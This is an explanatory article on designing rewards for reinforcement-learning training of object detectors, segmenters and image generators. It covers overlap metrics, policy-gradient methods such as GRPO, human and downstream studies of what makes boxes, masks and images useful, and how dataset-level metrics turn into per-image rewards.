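# Reward design for detection, segmentation and image generation

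## Detection, segmentation and generation as outputs trained by a single score

Object detection, image segmentation and image generation are three tasks in computer vision. A detector takes a photograph and returns rectangular boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person". A segmenter returns a mask that labels every pixel. An image generator takes a written description (the prompt) and returns a new picture.

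For years developers trained detection, segmentation and image generation models mainly by imitation, adjusting each model until it reproduced example outputs well. Many now add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a single number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, call this stage a standard way to improve flow models, one of the main families of image generator.

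### Outputs with many parts

A phone camera that draws a box around each face before a group photograph is running a detector. With five people in the frame, it can miss one, draw two boxes around one head, or draw a box so loose that it includes a neighbour's shoulder. Video-call software that blurs the background relies on a segmenter, whose mask can follow the face exactly but leave out a hand or include the back of the chair. An image generator asked for a birthday card with three red balloons to the left of a cake may get the colours right but draw four balloons or put the cake on the wrong side.

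Detection, segmentation and image generation each produce a structured output, a prediction made of many interdependent parts. The parts can fail separately, but nobody can judge them in isolation. A second box around a head, for example, is an error only because the first one is there. Zhang and Liu measured separate failures in image generation, using 31 prompts that each asked for one object in a given position relative to another. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had failed all 32 attempts at each prompt. Over 128 samples per prompt, it drew both objects 28% of the time, but it arranged them as the prompt asked in only 5% of the pictures that contained both.

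An output can also have a very large number of parts. *Falcon Perception-HD* (Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to mark objects with boxes and masks in scenes that contain hundreds of them. The reward is still one number for the whole response, which can run past 30,000 tokens, the small units the model outputs one at a time.

### IoU, precision, recall and average precision

The usual scores for boxes and masks begin with overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that a predicted region P and a true region T share, divided by the area they cover together:

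$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P \cup T)}$$

Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. They overlap in an area of 80 by 100, or 8,000 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. If the prediction is also 20 pixels too low, the overlap falls to 6,400, the combined area rises to 13,600, and the IoU drops to about 0.47.

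An evaluator then picks a threshold that a prediction must exceed to count as correct. *The Big Data Myth* (2023), a study of detectors trained on synthetic images, uses the common thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. The box that is off in one direction passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.75, and the box that is off in both directions fails at both thresholds.

A matching rule pairs predictions with true objects. Pairs that meet the threshold are true positives (TP), the remaining predictions are false positives (FP), and the remaining true objects are false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of true objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN). A detector that returns six face boxes for five people, four of them correct, has a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 4/5.

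Most detectors also attach a confidence to each box, and a user can trade recall for precision by discarding the less confident ones. Average precision (AP) measures this trade-off for one class. The evaluator sorts the boxes from most to least confident, adds them one at a time, records precision and recall after each, and takes the area under the resulting curve. COCO, a widely used benchmark of annotated everyday photographs, averages the best available precision at 101 evenly spaced levels of recall, as *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes. In the six-box example, AP under this rule is about 0.69 if the two wrong boxes rank third and fifth, and 0.80 if the same two boxes rank last.

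Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) gives the two forms that researchers report most: mAP@50, which uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP@50:95, which averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. People who work with COCO often use AP and mAP interchangeably, as *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) notes. The same measures apply to masks of individual objects, with overlap counted in pixels. A generated image usually has no single correct answer to compare it with, so it has to be scored in other ways, such as automatically checking that the requested objects are present.

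### Training by imitation

In imitation training, a developer collects inputs $x$ with annotated outputs $y$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the log-likelihood, $\sum \log P(y \mid x; \theta)$, so that the model gives the annotators' answers as much probability as possible. Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* that such a model can capture the data very well and still perform badly in use, because the objective does not measure performance in use.

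Rex-Omni, the detector presented in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo et al., 2025), writes each box coordinate as one of 1,000 tokens, from 0 to 999. When such a model is trained on likelihood, its penalty depends only on the probability it gives the annotated token. If the annotation is 412, a model that puts nearly all its probability on 413 can receive the same penalty as one that puts it on 900, although the first box is almost perfect and the second is useless. Jiang and colleagues consider this one reason why language-based detectors place boxes imprecisely.

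They trace duplicated and missing boxes to imitation training, in which the model always predicts the next token after the annotator's earlier tokens, never after its own, so it gets no practice at continuing from a mistake. The annotation also lists the objects in a fixed order, so a model that finds every object but lists them in a different order loses likelihood, even though, as Chaybouti and colleagues point out, precision and recall do not depend on order.

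Training an image generator to maximize likelihood may also fail to give users what they want. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) argue in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that most users care about things like how good the picture looks, and they cite earlier work in which pursuing likelihood more strictly often made the pictures worse.

Pinto and colleagues expected more data to improve the imitation, but they found it hard to know which data would fix a particular kind of error, since one has to run the model to see which bad outputs it tends to produce. They still use imitation as the first stage, because a model that started reward training from scratch would have to search an enormous space of outputs and would almost never produce one that earned a reward.

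### Training by reward

Reward training takes the imitation model and repeats a short cycle:

1. The model draws outputs for an input, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The scoring procedure gives each output a reward.
3. The training program subtracts a baseline, often the average reward.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that outputs above the baseline become more likely and outputs below it less likely.

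Methods of this type are policy gradients, "policy" being the RL term for the model under training. The classic one is REINFORCE. Its aim is to raise the expected reward, $\sum_y P(y \mid x; \theta)\, R(x, y)$. Only $P$ depends on $\theta$, and since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x; \theta)\big]$$

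The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling a few. Moving the parameters along the factor $\nabla_\theta \log P$ makes output $y$ more likely. REINFORCE applies this factor to the model's own output and weights it by the reward, whereas imitation applies it to the annotator's output with a weight of one.

In practice, $R - b$ replaces $R$, where $b$ is a baseline chosen to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, explains that subtracting any $b$ that does not depend on the sampled output leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the subtracted term averages to zero. Without a baseline, if every reward lies between 0.8 and 0.9, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every sample, and only the small differences between the pushes show which samples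 are better. Pinto and colleagues, who applied REINFORCE to detection, segmentation and the colouring of grey photographs, usually drew a second output for each image and used its reward as the baseline.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models that solve mathematics problems, draws a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and compares them with one another. An output with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

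$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and this advantage takes the place of $R - b$ as the weight. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-R1*, use GRPO to train a model that must box the one object a sentence describes. They draw eight responses per question and take the IoU of each box as its accuracy reward. With four responses instead of eight, and IoUs of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first box more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing.

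The same method also applies to masks and pictures. In *GenSeg-R1* (2026), the model again gives eight responses, each a box with some points. One version of the system passes these to a separate segmenter, SAM 2, and the IoU of the resulting mask is the main part of the reward. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a group of pictures generated from one prompt. A flow model turns random noise into a picture over many steps. Normally the starting noise determines every later step, so the steps have no probabilities to raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* therefore adds fresh noise at every step, and gives the reward only when the picture is complete.

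In GRPO, only differences between rewards within a group count. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the same advantages as the four IoUs above, so a trivial difference in quality can affect training as much as a large one. When all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that input. An all-or-nothing reward makes this likely on hard inputs. Zhang and Liu observe that if a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ samples contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a prompt that succeeds one time in fifty and a group of 24, that is about 62%. The model may still improve on such a prompt, because all prompts share one set of parameters and successes on other prompts can carry over. After Flow-GRPO training, the model solved the 31 difficult position prompts described earlier in 93% of samples.

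Basic GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. The reward does not identify which boxes are wrong, so if a response with five good boxes and one bad one scores above its group's average, training reinforces the bad box along with the good ones. Over many groups, such a box should appear more often in responses that score below average, so training should gradually correct the error.

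Many implementations add a KL penalty, a term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. According to *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), the penalty helps preserve the model's general abilities. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) adds that it discourages reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the model gets no better, or gets worse, at its intended use. However, Chaybouti and colleagues tried the penalty and saw no consistent benefit, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many developers of reasoning models have switched it off.

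### Reward, metric and intended use

In the REINFORCE formula the reward is only a multiplier, so it does not need to be differentiated. This matters for structured outputs. For example, the number of boxes with an IoU above 0.5 is a step function. Moving a box by a pixel usually leaves the count unchanged, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and ordinary gradient training gets no guidance from it. A policy gradient needs only the count itself. Black and colleagues trained an image generator on the size of the compressed image file, which a user cannot control through a prompt, and Pinto and colleagues remark that user feedback would work as well as a computed score.

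Almost any score can be the reward, so it helps to distinguish the reward from the evaluation metric and the intended use. The reward is the number that training raises, one output at a time. An evaluation metric, such as mAP, is the number that researchers report afterwards, usually over a whole test set. The intended use is what a person or a downstream system needs the output for, and there may be no number that measures it. The reward and the metric are both proxies, meaning scores that stand in for success at the intended use.

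Even in a simple case, the proxies can favor a detector that is less useful for the task. A shop wants to count the people waiting at the till, and there are five. One detector boxes all five, each with an IoU of 0.67. Another boxes four of them with an IoU of 0.96 and misses the fifth. Neither draws any extra boxes. The first detector has an AP of 1 at the four thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65 and 0 at the other six, so its mAP@50:95 is 0.40. The second scores 0.80, but only the first gives the shop the right count, so training on this metric would favor the wrong detector for the shop. Tighter boxes might well be more useful for a robot arm that has to grasp an object.

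Pinto and colleagues treat existing metrics as the goal in their experiments, but warn that the metrics and the goal might differ significantly in a real application. The designer therefore has to choose which score to use as the reward and check how training a model to raise it affects the boxes, masks and images it produces.

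## What users want from boxes, masks and images

To write a reward that reflects the intended use, a designer needs to find out how well outputs serve that use. The designer can show people outputs and record which ones they like (preference), or have people do a job with the outputs and record their speed and mistakes (human performance). If the output goes to another program, the designer can run that program on the output and record the results (downstream performance).

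The same box can rate differently on preference, human performance and downstream performance. Suppose a car park uses a detector that boxes number plates. A guard prefers a tight box to a loose one that includes half the bumper, because it looks tidier, but reads the plate equally well with either. A program that crops the image to the box and reads the characters can usually ignore the bumper, but if the tight box cuts off the last character, the program returns the wrong plate. The guard still reads the plate correctly because the rest of the picture is visible.

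### Which boxes people prefer

In *Humans Disagree with the IoU for Measuring Object Detector Localization Error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) measured which boxes people prefer in four online studies with more than 70 participants. They resized or moved the annotated boxes on COCO photographs, which let them hold the IoU fixed while changing something else. In the first study, participants saw a small and a large box with the same centre, proportions and IoU, and either chose one or answered that the size did not matter.

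A box that lies entirely inside the true box has an IoU equal to the share of the true box it covers. A box that encloses the true box has an IoU equal to the true box's area divided by the larger box's area. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, a square box inside it with an IoU of 0.5 measures about 71 by 71 and leaves out half of the true area. An enclosing square box with the same IoU measures about 141 by 141 and includes the whole true box plus an equal area of background.

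Participants preferred the large box at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, whatever the size of the object. At 0.9 they mostly had no preference, which makes sense because the two boxes in the example would then be about 95 and 105 pixels wide.

In the second study, participants saw one box at a time and accepted or rejected it. They accepted boxes larger than the object more often than not, even at an IoU of 0.3. They clearly accepted boxes smaller than the object only at 0.7 and 0.9, or at 0.5 if the object was large. The usual threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject many loose boxes that participants accepted, and pass tight boxes around smaller objects that they did not clearly accept.

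The other two studies moved the box up, down or sideways until the IoU fell to 0.5, which for a sideways move means shifting it by a third of its width. Participants mostly did not mind which side the box covered when the object was symmetrical. When it was asymmetrical, they wanted the box to cover the front and clearly accepted only boxes that did. Strafforello and colleagues suggest that people choose boxes that help them identify the object. A dog, for example, may be harder to identify when the box cuts off its head than when it cuts off its tail.

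A reward that followed these preferences would penalize a box more for missing part of an object than for including background, and it would need annotations of which end of the object is the front. The evidence for such a reward is still limited. The participants came from the researchers' own group and their peers, each position study used only 20 images, and nobody had to use the boxes for a task.

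### How people work with imperfect boxes

de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024), in *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, did give people a job. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, counted the sea creatures in 30 aquarium photographs, with about 36 participants for each type of display. The researchers again started from annotated boxes. They moved each box in a random direction until its IoU was 0.5, added false boxes at random places until the number had doubled, or deleted half the boxes. They also tried replacing each box with a small red dot at its centre. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire about how far they trusted the system.

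| Display | Mean counting error | Mean seconds per image | Trust (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 3.7 | 18.6 | – |
| Exact boxes | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 |
| Boxes shifted to IoU 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 |
| False boxes added | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 |
| Half the boxes missing | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 |
| Centre dots | 0.7 | 15.8 | 57.7 |
| Shifted centre dots | 1.5 | 18.5 | 63.7 |

People counted as well with the shifted boxes as with the exact ones (the small difference in error was not significant) and trusted them about as much, but they took almost 13 seconds longer per image. That adds about three and a half hours over a thousand photographs, so even measuring human performance requires deciding how to weigh errors against time.

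False and missing boxes did more damage to the counts. de Witte and colleagues conclude that a detector whose boxes go to people should aim for a high F1 score rather than a high IoU. F1 combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Doubling the number of boxes by adding false ones gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Deleting half of the boxes gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so F1 is 0.67 in both cases. Counting errors were also similar, but only the false boxes slowed people down significantly compared with exact boxes, a difference that F1 doesn't measure.

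Participants also distrusted displays that helped them. They rated their trust in displays with false or missing boxes below 30 out of 100, yet made roughly a third fewer errors with them than with no boxes. A designer who used trust as the reward might therefore discard a useful detector.

People counted most accurately with the dots, making half as many errors as with exact boxes. One explanation de Witte and colleagues offer is that neighbouring boxes overlap and form shapes that look like more boxes. Yet a dot measured only 9 by 9 pixels. Scored as a box around a creature 100 pixels wide and tall, it would have an IoU of 0.008 and fail every common threshold.

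Someone can dislike a box and still work well with it, because a task may use only part of its information. Counting needs one mark per animal, and the exact edges hardly matter. The shifted boxes kept their original size, so a biologist could still have estimated each fish's length from them, but a publisher cutting out a picture of each fish would have lost part of the animal. Conversely, the large boxes that Strafforello and colleagues' participants liked would overlap more in a crowded tank and might make counting harder, though neither study tested this.

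The aquarium study covers one task and 30 hand-picked images, and its errors may be easier for people to catch than those of a real detector. People can easily dismiss a false box in empty water, but a real detector is more likely to box a rock that looks like a fish. It is also likely to miss the small, dim or half-hidden animals that people overlook.

### Boxes for a driving system

In a self-driving car, the immediate user of a box is the planner, the program that chooses the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) objected in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that mAP counts a missed parked car in the distance as heavily as a missed car braking just ahead. They proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change the plan.

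They first trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a car will go over the next few seconds, given a map and the surrounding objects. To score a detector, they run this network once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the two predictions:

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true objects}) \,\big\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected objects})\big)$$

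Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position a time $\Delta$ from now, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores zero. When the researchers deleted five vehicles from each scene, the PKL penalty was larger if the vehicles were close or fast. The nuScenes detection score (NDS), a common driving metric that combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed, stayed about the same regardless of the vehicles' distance or speed.

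Philion and colleagues then chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS gave opposite rankings of which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. People's choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. The study measured people's preferences but not how a car drove with those errors, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

The right score also depends on what the car is for. In one scene, a car was waiting at a traffic light when the detector reported several pedestrians who did not exist. PKL hardly penalised this, since the car would have waited anyway. But Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robot taxi must correctly detect people on the pavement to find its passenger.

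Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared several metrics with driving performance in simulation. They tested 16 detectors in the same simulated car, each on 36 routes. NDS had a correlation of 0.85 with the simulator's driving score, which combines route completion with collisions and traffic violations. The correlation was about 0.80 for average precision and 0.78 for a planner-based metric, the average distance between the paths planned from true and from detected objects. Average precision also correlated more strongly with the number of collisions, at 0.90 against 0.77 for the planner-based metric.

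These results give reason to doubt that a planner-based score must be better, but Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL and used only one planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that planner-based scores can be compared only when they come from the same planner, so a carmaker that changed its planner would have to score its detectors again.

Schreier and colleagues also gave nearby objects more weight in average precision. Its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the overall driving score fell, because this weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. Passengers in a hurry might therefore prefer a different weighting from pedestrians.

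Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, build the direction of an error into the overlap score. Suppose the car ahead occupies the stretch of road from 8 to 12 metres away. One detector places it from 7 to 11 metres and another from 9 to 13. Both predictions have an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6, but the second could lead the planner to believe that it has a metre more room than it does. Their ego-centric IoU weights each point of the true box $T$ by $(d_c/d)^\alpha$, where $d$ is the point's distance from the observing car, $d_c$ is the distance of the box's centre, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $w$ for weighted area and $P$ for the predicted box,

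$$\text{EC-IoU} = \frac{w(P \cap T)}{w(T) + \text{area}(P) - \text{area}(P \cap T)}$$

If the car ahead is treated as a thin strip and $\alpha = 2$, the nearer prediction scores 0.66 and the farther one 0.54.

Liao and colleagues added this score to the training of a complete driving model. With $\alpha = 4$, the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who chose the model with the higher NDS would therefore have chosen the one with more collisions. The collisions were between planned paths and recorded traffic, which cannot react, so the gain on a real road could differ. Two stand-alone detectors trained with the same score improved on both safety and standard metrics, so improving safety does not always reduce accuracy.

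Other researchers have changed what counts as a correct box. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) measures the distance between corners instead of centres, because a planner needs to know how much clearance it has. If a lorry's box has the right centre but the wrong angle, a corner can stick out into the next lane. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) studied scores for planned paths. Across eight driving methods, it found no significant correlation between a path's distance from the recorded human path and the quality of simulated driving. A score that included safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with that quality.

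### Masks for doctors and treatment plans

Medical researchers usually score a mask with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area (or volume) shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the sum of their areas. Dice is closely related to IoU and, like IoU, can give the same score to different kinds of error. If a mask covers 80% of a tumour and nothing else, its Dice is 160/180, or 0.89. If it covers the whole tumour plus healthy tissue equal to a quarter of the tumour's volume, its Dice is 200/225, also 0.89. In radiotherapy, the first error could leave part of the tumour untreated and the second could irradiate healthy tissue.

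*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for choosing medical image metrics. Users first describe their problem in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as whether a structure's boundary, volume or centre matters most, how small the structures are and how reliable the annotations are. A decision tree then leads from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. For example, radiotherapy planning needs exact outlines, whereas a biologist tracking cells through a video may care more about their centres. The same network could produce masks for both uses, but the procedure would lead to different metrics for each.

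Metrics Reloaded recommends choosing the metric to fit the medical need, then choosing a training objective to fit the metric. Its recommendations are based on agreement among more than 70 experts, because there is no list of correct metrics to test them against. The procedure is therefore a careful record of what experts want, but this agreement doesn't show whether following it helps patients.

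In radiotherapy, clinicians correct the outlines and software then plans the radiation dose from them, so segmentation metrics can be checked against both. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a study of corrections by Vaassen and colleagues, covering 20 lung cancer patients. The length of outline that had to be added or redrawn correlated at 0.87 with the time clinicians spent on corrections. Dice correlated more weakly, at −0.32 (negative because better overlap should mean less work). Even the redrawn length correlated only weakly with the proportion of time saved, at −0.38.

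Results are mixed on whether more accurate outlines go with better doses. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* also reports an analysis of algorithms entered in a head-and-neck segmentation challenge, which found no clear correlation between the accuracy of the outlines and whether the resulting plans met the dose limits. But for the target region in rectal cancer, *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* reports a moderate correlation of 0.63 between Dice and the change in how closely the dose fits the target. The results may differ because a plan shapes the dose around the target, while a nearby organ may lie anywhere in the dose pattern.

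*Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* explains why the location of an outline error matters so much. A small error can greatly change an organ's estimated dose where the dose falls steeply, while a much larger one may barely change it where the dose is low and even. For example, if the dose drops by 4 units per millimetre, misplacing an edge by 2 millimetres makes the dose estimate at that edge wrong by 8 units.

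A high Dice score can also hide an error that is small but important. In a scan of the aorta and its branches with 100,000 labelled voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), a mask that misses only one branch of 500 voxels still has a Dice score of 0.997, though a surgeon may need that branch. *Towards the Automatic Segmentation, Modeling and Meshing of the Aortic Vessel Tree* (2025), which reviews a competition on this task, recommends giving the branches extra weight in training.

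Few researchers measure these benefits. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviewed 13 studies of models that outline radiotherapy targets from prompts. In six, a radiation oncologist judged the outlines; two reported how long outlining took, and none measured the effect on dose. A designer who wants to base a reward on treatment would therefore find much more data on overlap than on effects a patient would notice.

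### Pictures: the request, the quality and the choice

People who ask for a picture want it to show what they described. A birthday card with three balloons and a cake should have those objects in the right number, colour and place. Visual quality is separate from this fidelity to the request, because a card can be beautifully lit but wrongly show four balloons, or show the right objects but have a smeared cake. The standard for quality also depends on the prompt, since someone who asks for a child's crayon drawing does not want photographic polish.

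A prompt for a picture of a cake may leave the flavour, background and style undecided. People often want to choose these themselves, and many don't know what they want until they see it. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of liking any one design. With four independent designs, the chance that they like at least one is $1 - 0.7^4$, or about 76%. With four near-copies, it stays at about 30%. A reward that scores one picture at a time can give both sets the same total, even though the varied set is much more useful to this user.

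A vote between two pictures mixes these wishes. The voter may have chosen a card because it had the right number of balloons or because it had nicer colours, and the vote alone is not enough to tell which. The vote also depends on the voter's taste.

Some images also serve a practical purpose. An illustration in a furniture manual should help the reader assemble a shelf, and a drawing that shows every screw may do this better than a more attractive one. A designer could test this by timing readers and counting their mistakes, much as de Witte and colleagues did with boxes.

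Sometimes the viewer of a generated image is a program. *WorldLens* (2025) evaluates models that generate driving footage partly by running a detector, trained on real footage, over the generated frames. The frames score well if the detector finds the expected vehicles and people in the right places. An attractive street scene would score lower if a distant cyclist had blended into the background. The score covers only what the detector is trained to find, so a frame could pass and still look wrong to a person.

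Medical imaging has a similar test. *M-Gaussian* (2026) reconstructs a brain volume from several stacks of MRI slices and tests how well a program can then segment the result. Of the four methods compared, M-Gaussian had the highest Dice score on four of six brain structures, but NeSVoR did better on the cerebellum and the deep grey matter. A researcher who studies the cerebellum might reasonably prefer NeSVoR, even though M-Gaussian scored higher on more structures.

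### One weed detector, two growers

Weed detectors guide machines that treat individual plants instead of a whole field. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture* (2026) still scores their accuracy with precision, recall, F1 and mAP, but growers may care about other things. *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture* (2021) points out that a detector with a fairly low mAP can be good enough, because the spray nozzle is imprecise anyway. It measures how many weeds lie wholly inside the sprayed area and how much ground gets sprayed. *Deep Learning Techniques for In-Crop Weed Identification* (2021), however, stresses precision, because false detections can damage the crop.

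Suppose two lettuce growers use the same weed detector. The first sprays a herbicide that lettuce tolerates. A missed weed gets a penalty of 10 points because it will spread seed, while a sprayed lettuce gets a penalty of 1 because it only wastes a little herbicide. The second grower uses a blade that cuts whatever the detector boxes. The penalty for a missed weed is now 1, since a worker can pull it up later, and the penalty for cutting a lettuce is 10, since the plant is lost.

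For a photograph with 12 weeds, the detector produces two possible outputs:

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Weeds boxed | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Lettuces boxed by mistake | 6 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reward for the spraying grower | −6 | −40 |
| Reward for the cutting grower | −60 | −4 |

If GRPO compares just these two outputs, the spraying grower's reward gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. The cutting grower's reward gives the opposite, so every update that helps one grower pushes the model away from what the other needs. With F1 as the reward, the two outputs tie and the model learns nothing from the photograph.

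The growers might still share a detector if it gave each box a reliable confidence score, since the spraying grower could keep the doubtful boxes and the cutting grower could discard them. This works only to the extent that the model assigns higher confidence to weeds than to lettuces. Training on the average of the two rewards would be unfair to the spraying grower. Output A averages −33 and output B −22, so the model would learn to favour B and leave that grower with a third of the weeds.

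## From a metric over a whole dataset to a reward for one image

To train a model to improve a whole-dataset metric such as mAP, a designer has to convert the metric into a reward for a single image, but many metrics have no exact conversion.

### Metrics that do and do not split into per-image scores

A metric is decomposable if it is an average of scores that each depend on one image:

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(x_i, y_i)$$

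Here $y_i$ is the output for image $x_i$, and the score $m$ can also use that image's annotation. Suppose a model draws a box around one object in each of three photographs, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The metric is the mean IoU, which is 0.6. Raising the last IoU to 0.6 raises the mean by 0.1, regardless of the other two IoUs. IoU can therefore serve as the reward for each image, and any increase in the average reward raises the metric by the same amount.

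Panoptic quality (PQ) does not split in this way. It is the usual metric for panoptic segmentation, in which a model gives every pixel a class and also separates individual objects, so that two people standing together get two segments. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) defines it for each class as

$$\text{PQ} = \frac{\sum_{(p,g) \in TP} \text{IoU}(p,g)}{|TP| + \tfrac{1}{2}|FP| + \tfrac{1}{2}|FN|}$$

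TP, FP and FN mean the same as for boxes, with a predicted segment $p$ matching a true segment $g$ if their IoU is above 0.5. For each class, PQ equals the mean IoU of the matched segments multiplied by F1. The evaluator pools TP, FP and FN from all test images before computing PQ for each class, then averages PQ over the classes.

Suppose a test set has two images and one class. Image 1 contains one object, which the model finds with an IoU of 0.8. Image 2 contains no object, but the model predicts one. Scored separately, the images get 0.8 / 1 = 0.80 and 0 / 0.5 = 0, an average of 0.40. The pooled score is 0.8 / (1 + 0.5), or 0.53.

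The two calculations can also rank models differently. In the next example, every match has an IoU of 0.8 and neither model predicts a false segment.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found in a crowded image | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Objects found in a sparse image | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Average of per-image PQ | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Pooled PQ | 0.76 | 0.56 |

With per-image PQ as the reward, training would favour B, although A has the better score on the metric that researchers report.

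Labelling pixels by class alone raises the same difficulty. The common per-dataset IoU adds up correct and incorrect pixels over all images before dividing (*Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, 2023). Berman, Rannen Triki and Blaschko (*The Lovász-Softmax loss*, 2017) found that training for per-image IoU generally gave a lower per-dataset IoU than ordinary likelihood training. They attribute this mainly to classes that are absent from an image. If a photograph contains no cat and the model labels a single pixel as cat, that photograph's IoU for cats drops from 1 to 0, while the per-dataset IoU barely changes. Models trained on per-image IoU predicted fewer spurious classes, but sometimes missed real objects that were hard to detect.

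The per-image score may be a better goal than the pooled score. Berman and colleagues cite earlier work in which per-image IoU agreed better with human perception, because it reduces the bias towards large objects. Someone who looks at one mask at a time may also care more about the per-image score.

mAP also depends on how the confidence scores of boxes from different images rank against one another. Suppose two photographs contain one dog each. In the first, the detector gives the correct box a confidence of 0.9 and a false box 0.8. In the second, it gives the correct box 0.6 and a false box 0.5. Each photograph alone has an AP of 1, because its correct box ranks first. When the boxes are pooled, the false box from the first photograph ranks above the correct box from the second, and AP falls to about 0.83. If the detector raised both confidences in the second photograph by 0.35, the pooled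 AP would return to 1, although the boxes and each photograph's own AP would be unchanged.

### Earlier ways to train on such metrics

Earlier researchers tried to raise these metrics with ordinary gradient training. Besides the pooling, they had to deal with the metrics' flat slopes.

One answer is a surrogate loss, a smoother function that a developer minimises in place of the metric. Berman and colleagues built one for IoU. They give each pixel an error between 0 and 1, sort the errors from largest to smallest, and weight each by how much 1 − IoU grows when that pixel is added to the set of mistakes. To get closer to the pooled metric, they average only over the classes present in the current batch of images. On the Pascal VOC test set, the per-dataset IoU rose from 76.4% to 79.0%. Drawing training images evenly from all classes raised it to 78.05% with the ordinary loss, so much of the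 gain did not need the new one.

Henderson and Ferrari (2016), in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*, trained a detector on mAP by using a "pseudogradient" in place of the gradient that mAP lacks. In one version, they found how far a confidence score had to move before AP changed, divided the change in AP by that distance, and averaged the results for moving up and moving down. Their detector performed only as well as a standard one. They computed mAP on each small batch of training images, so training raised the average of the batch scores rather than mAP over the whole dataset.

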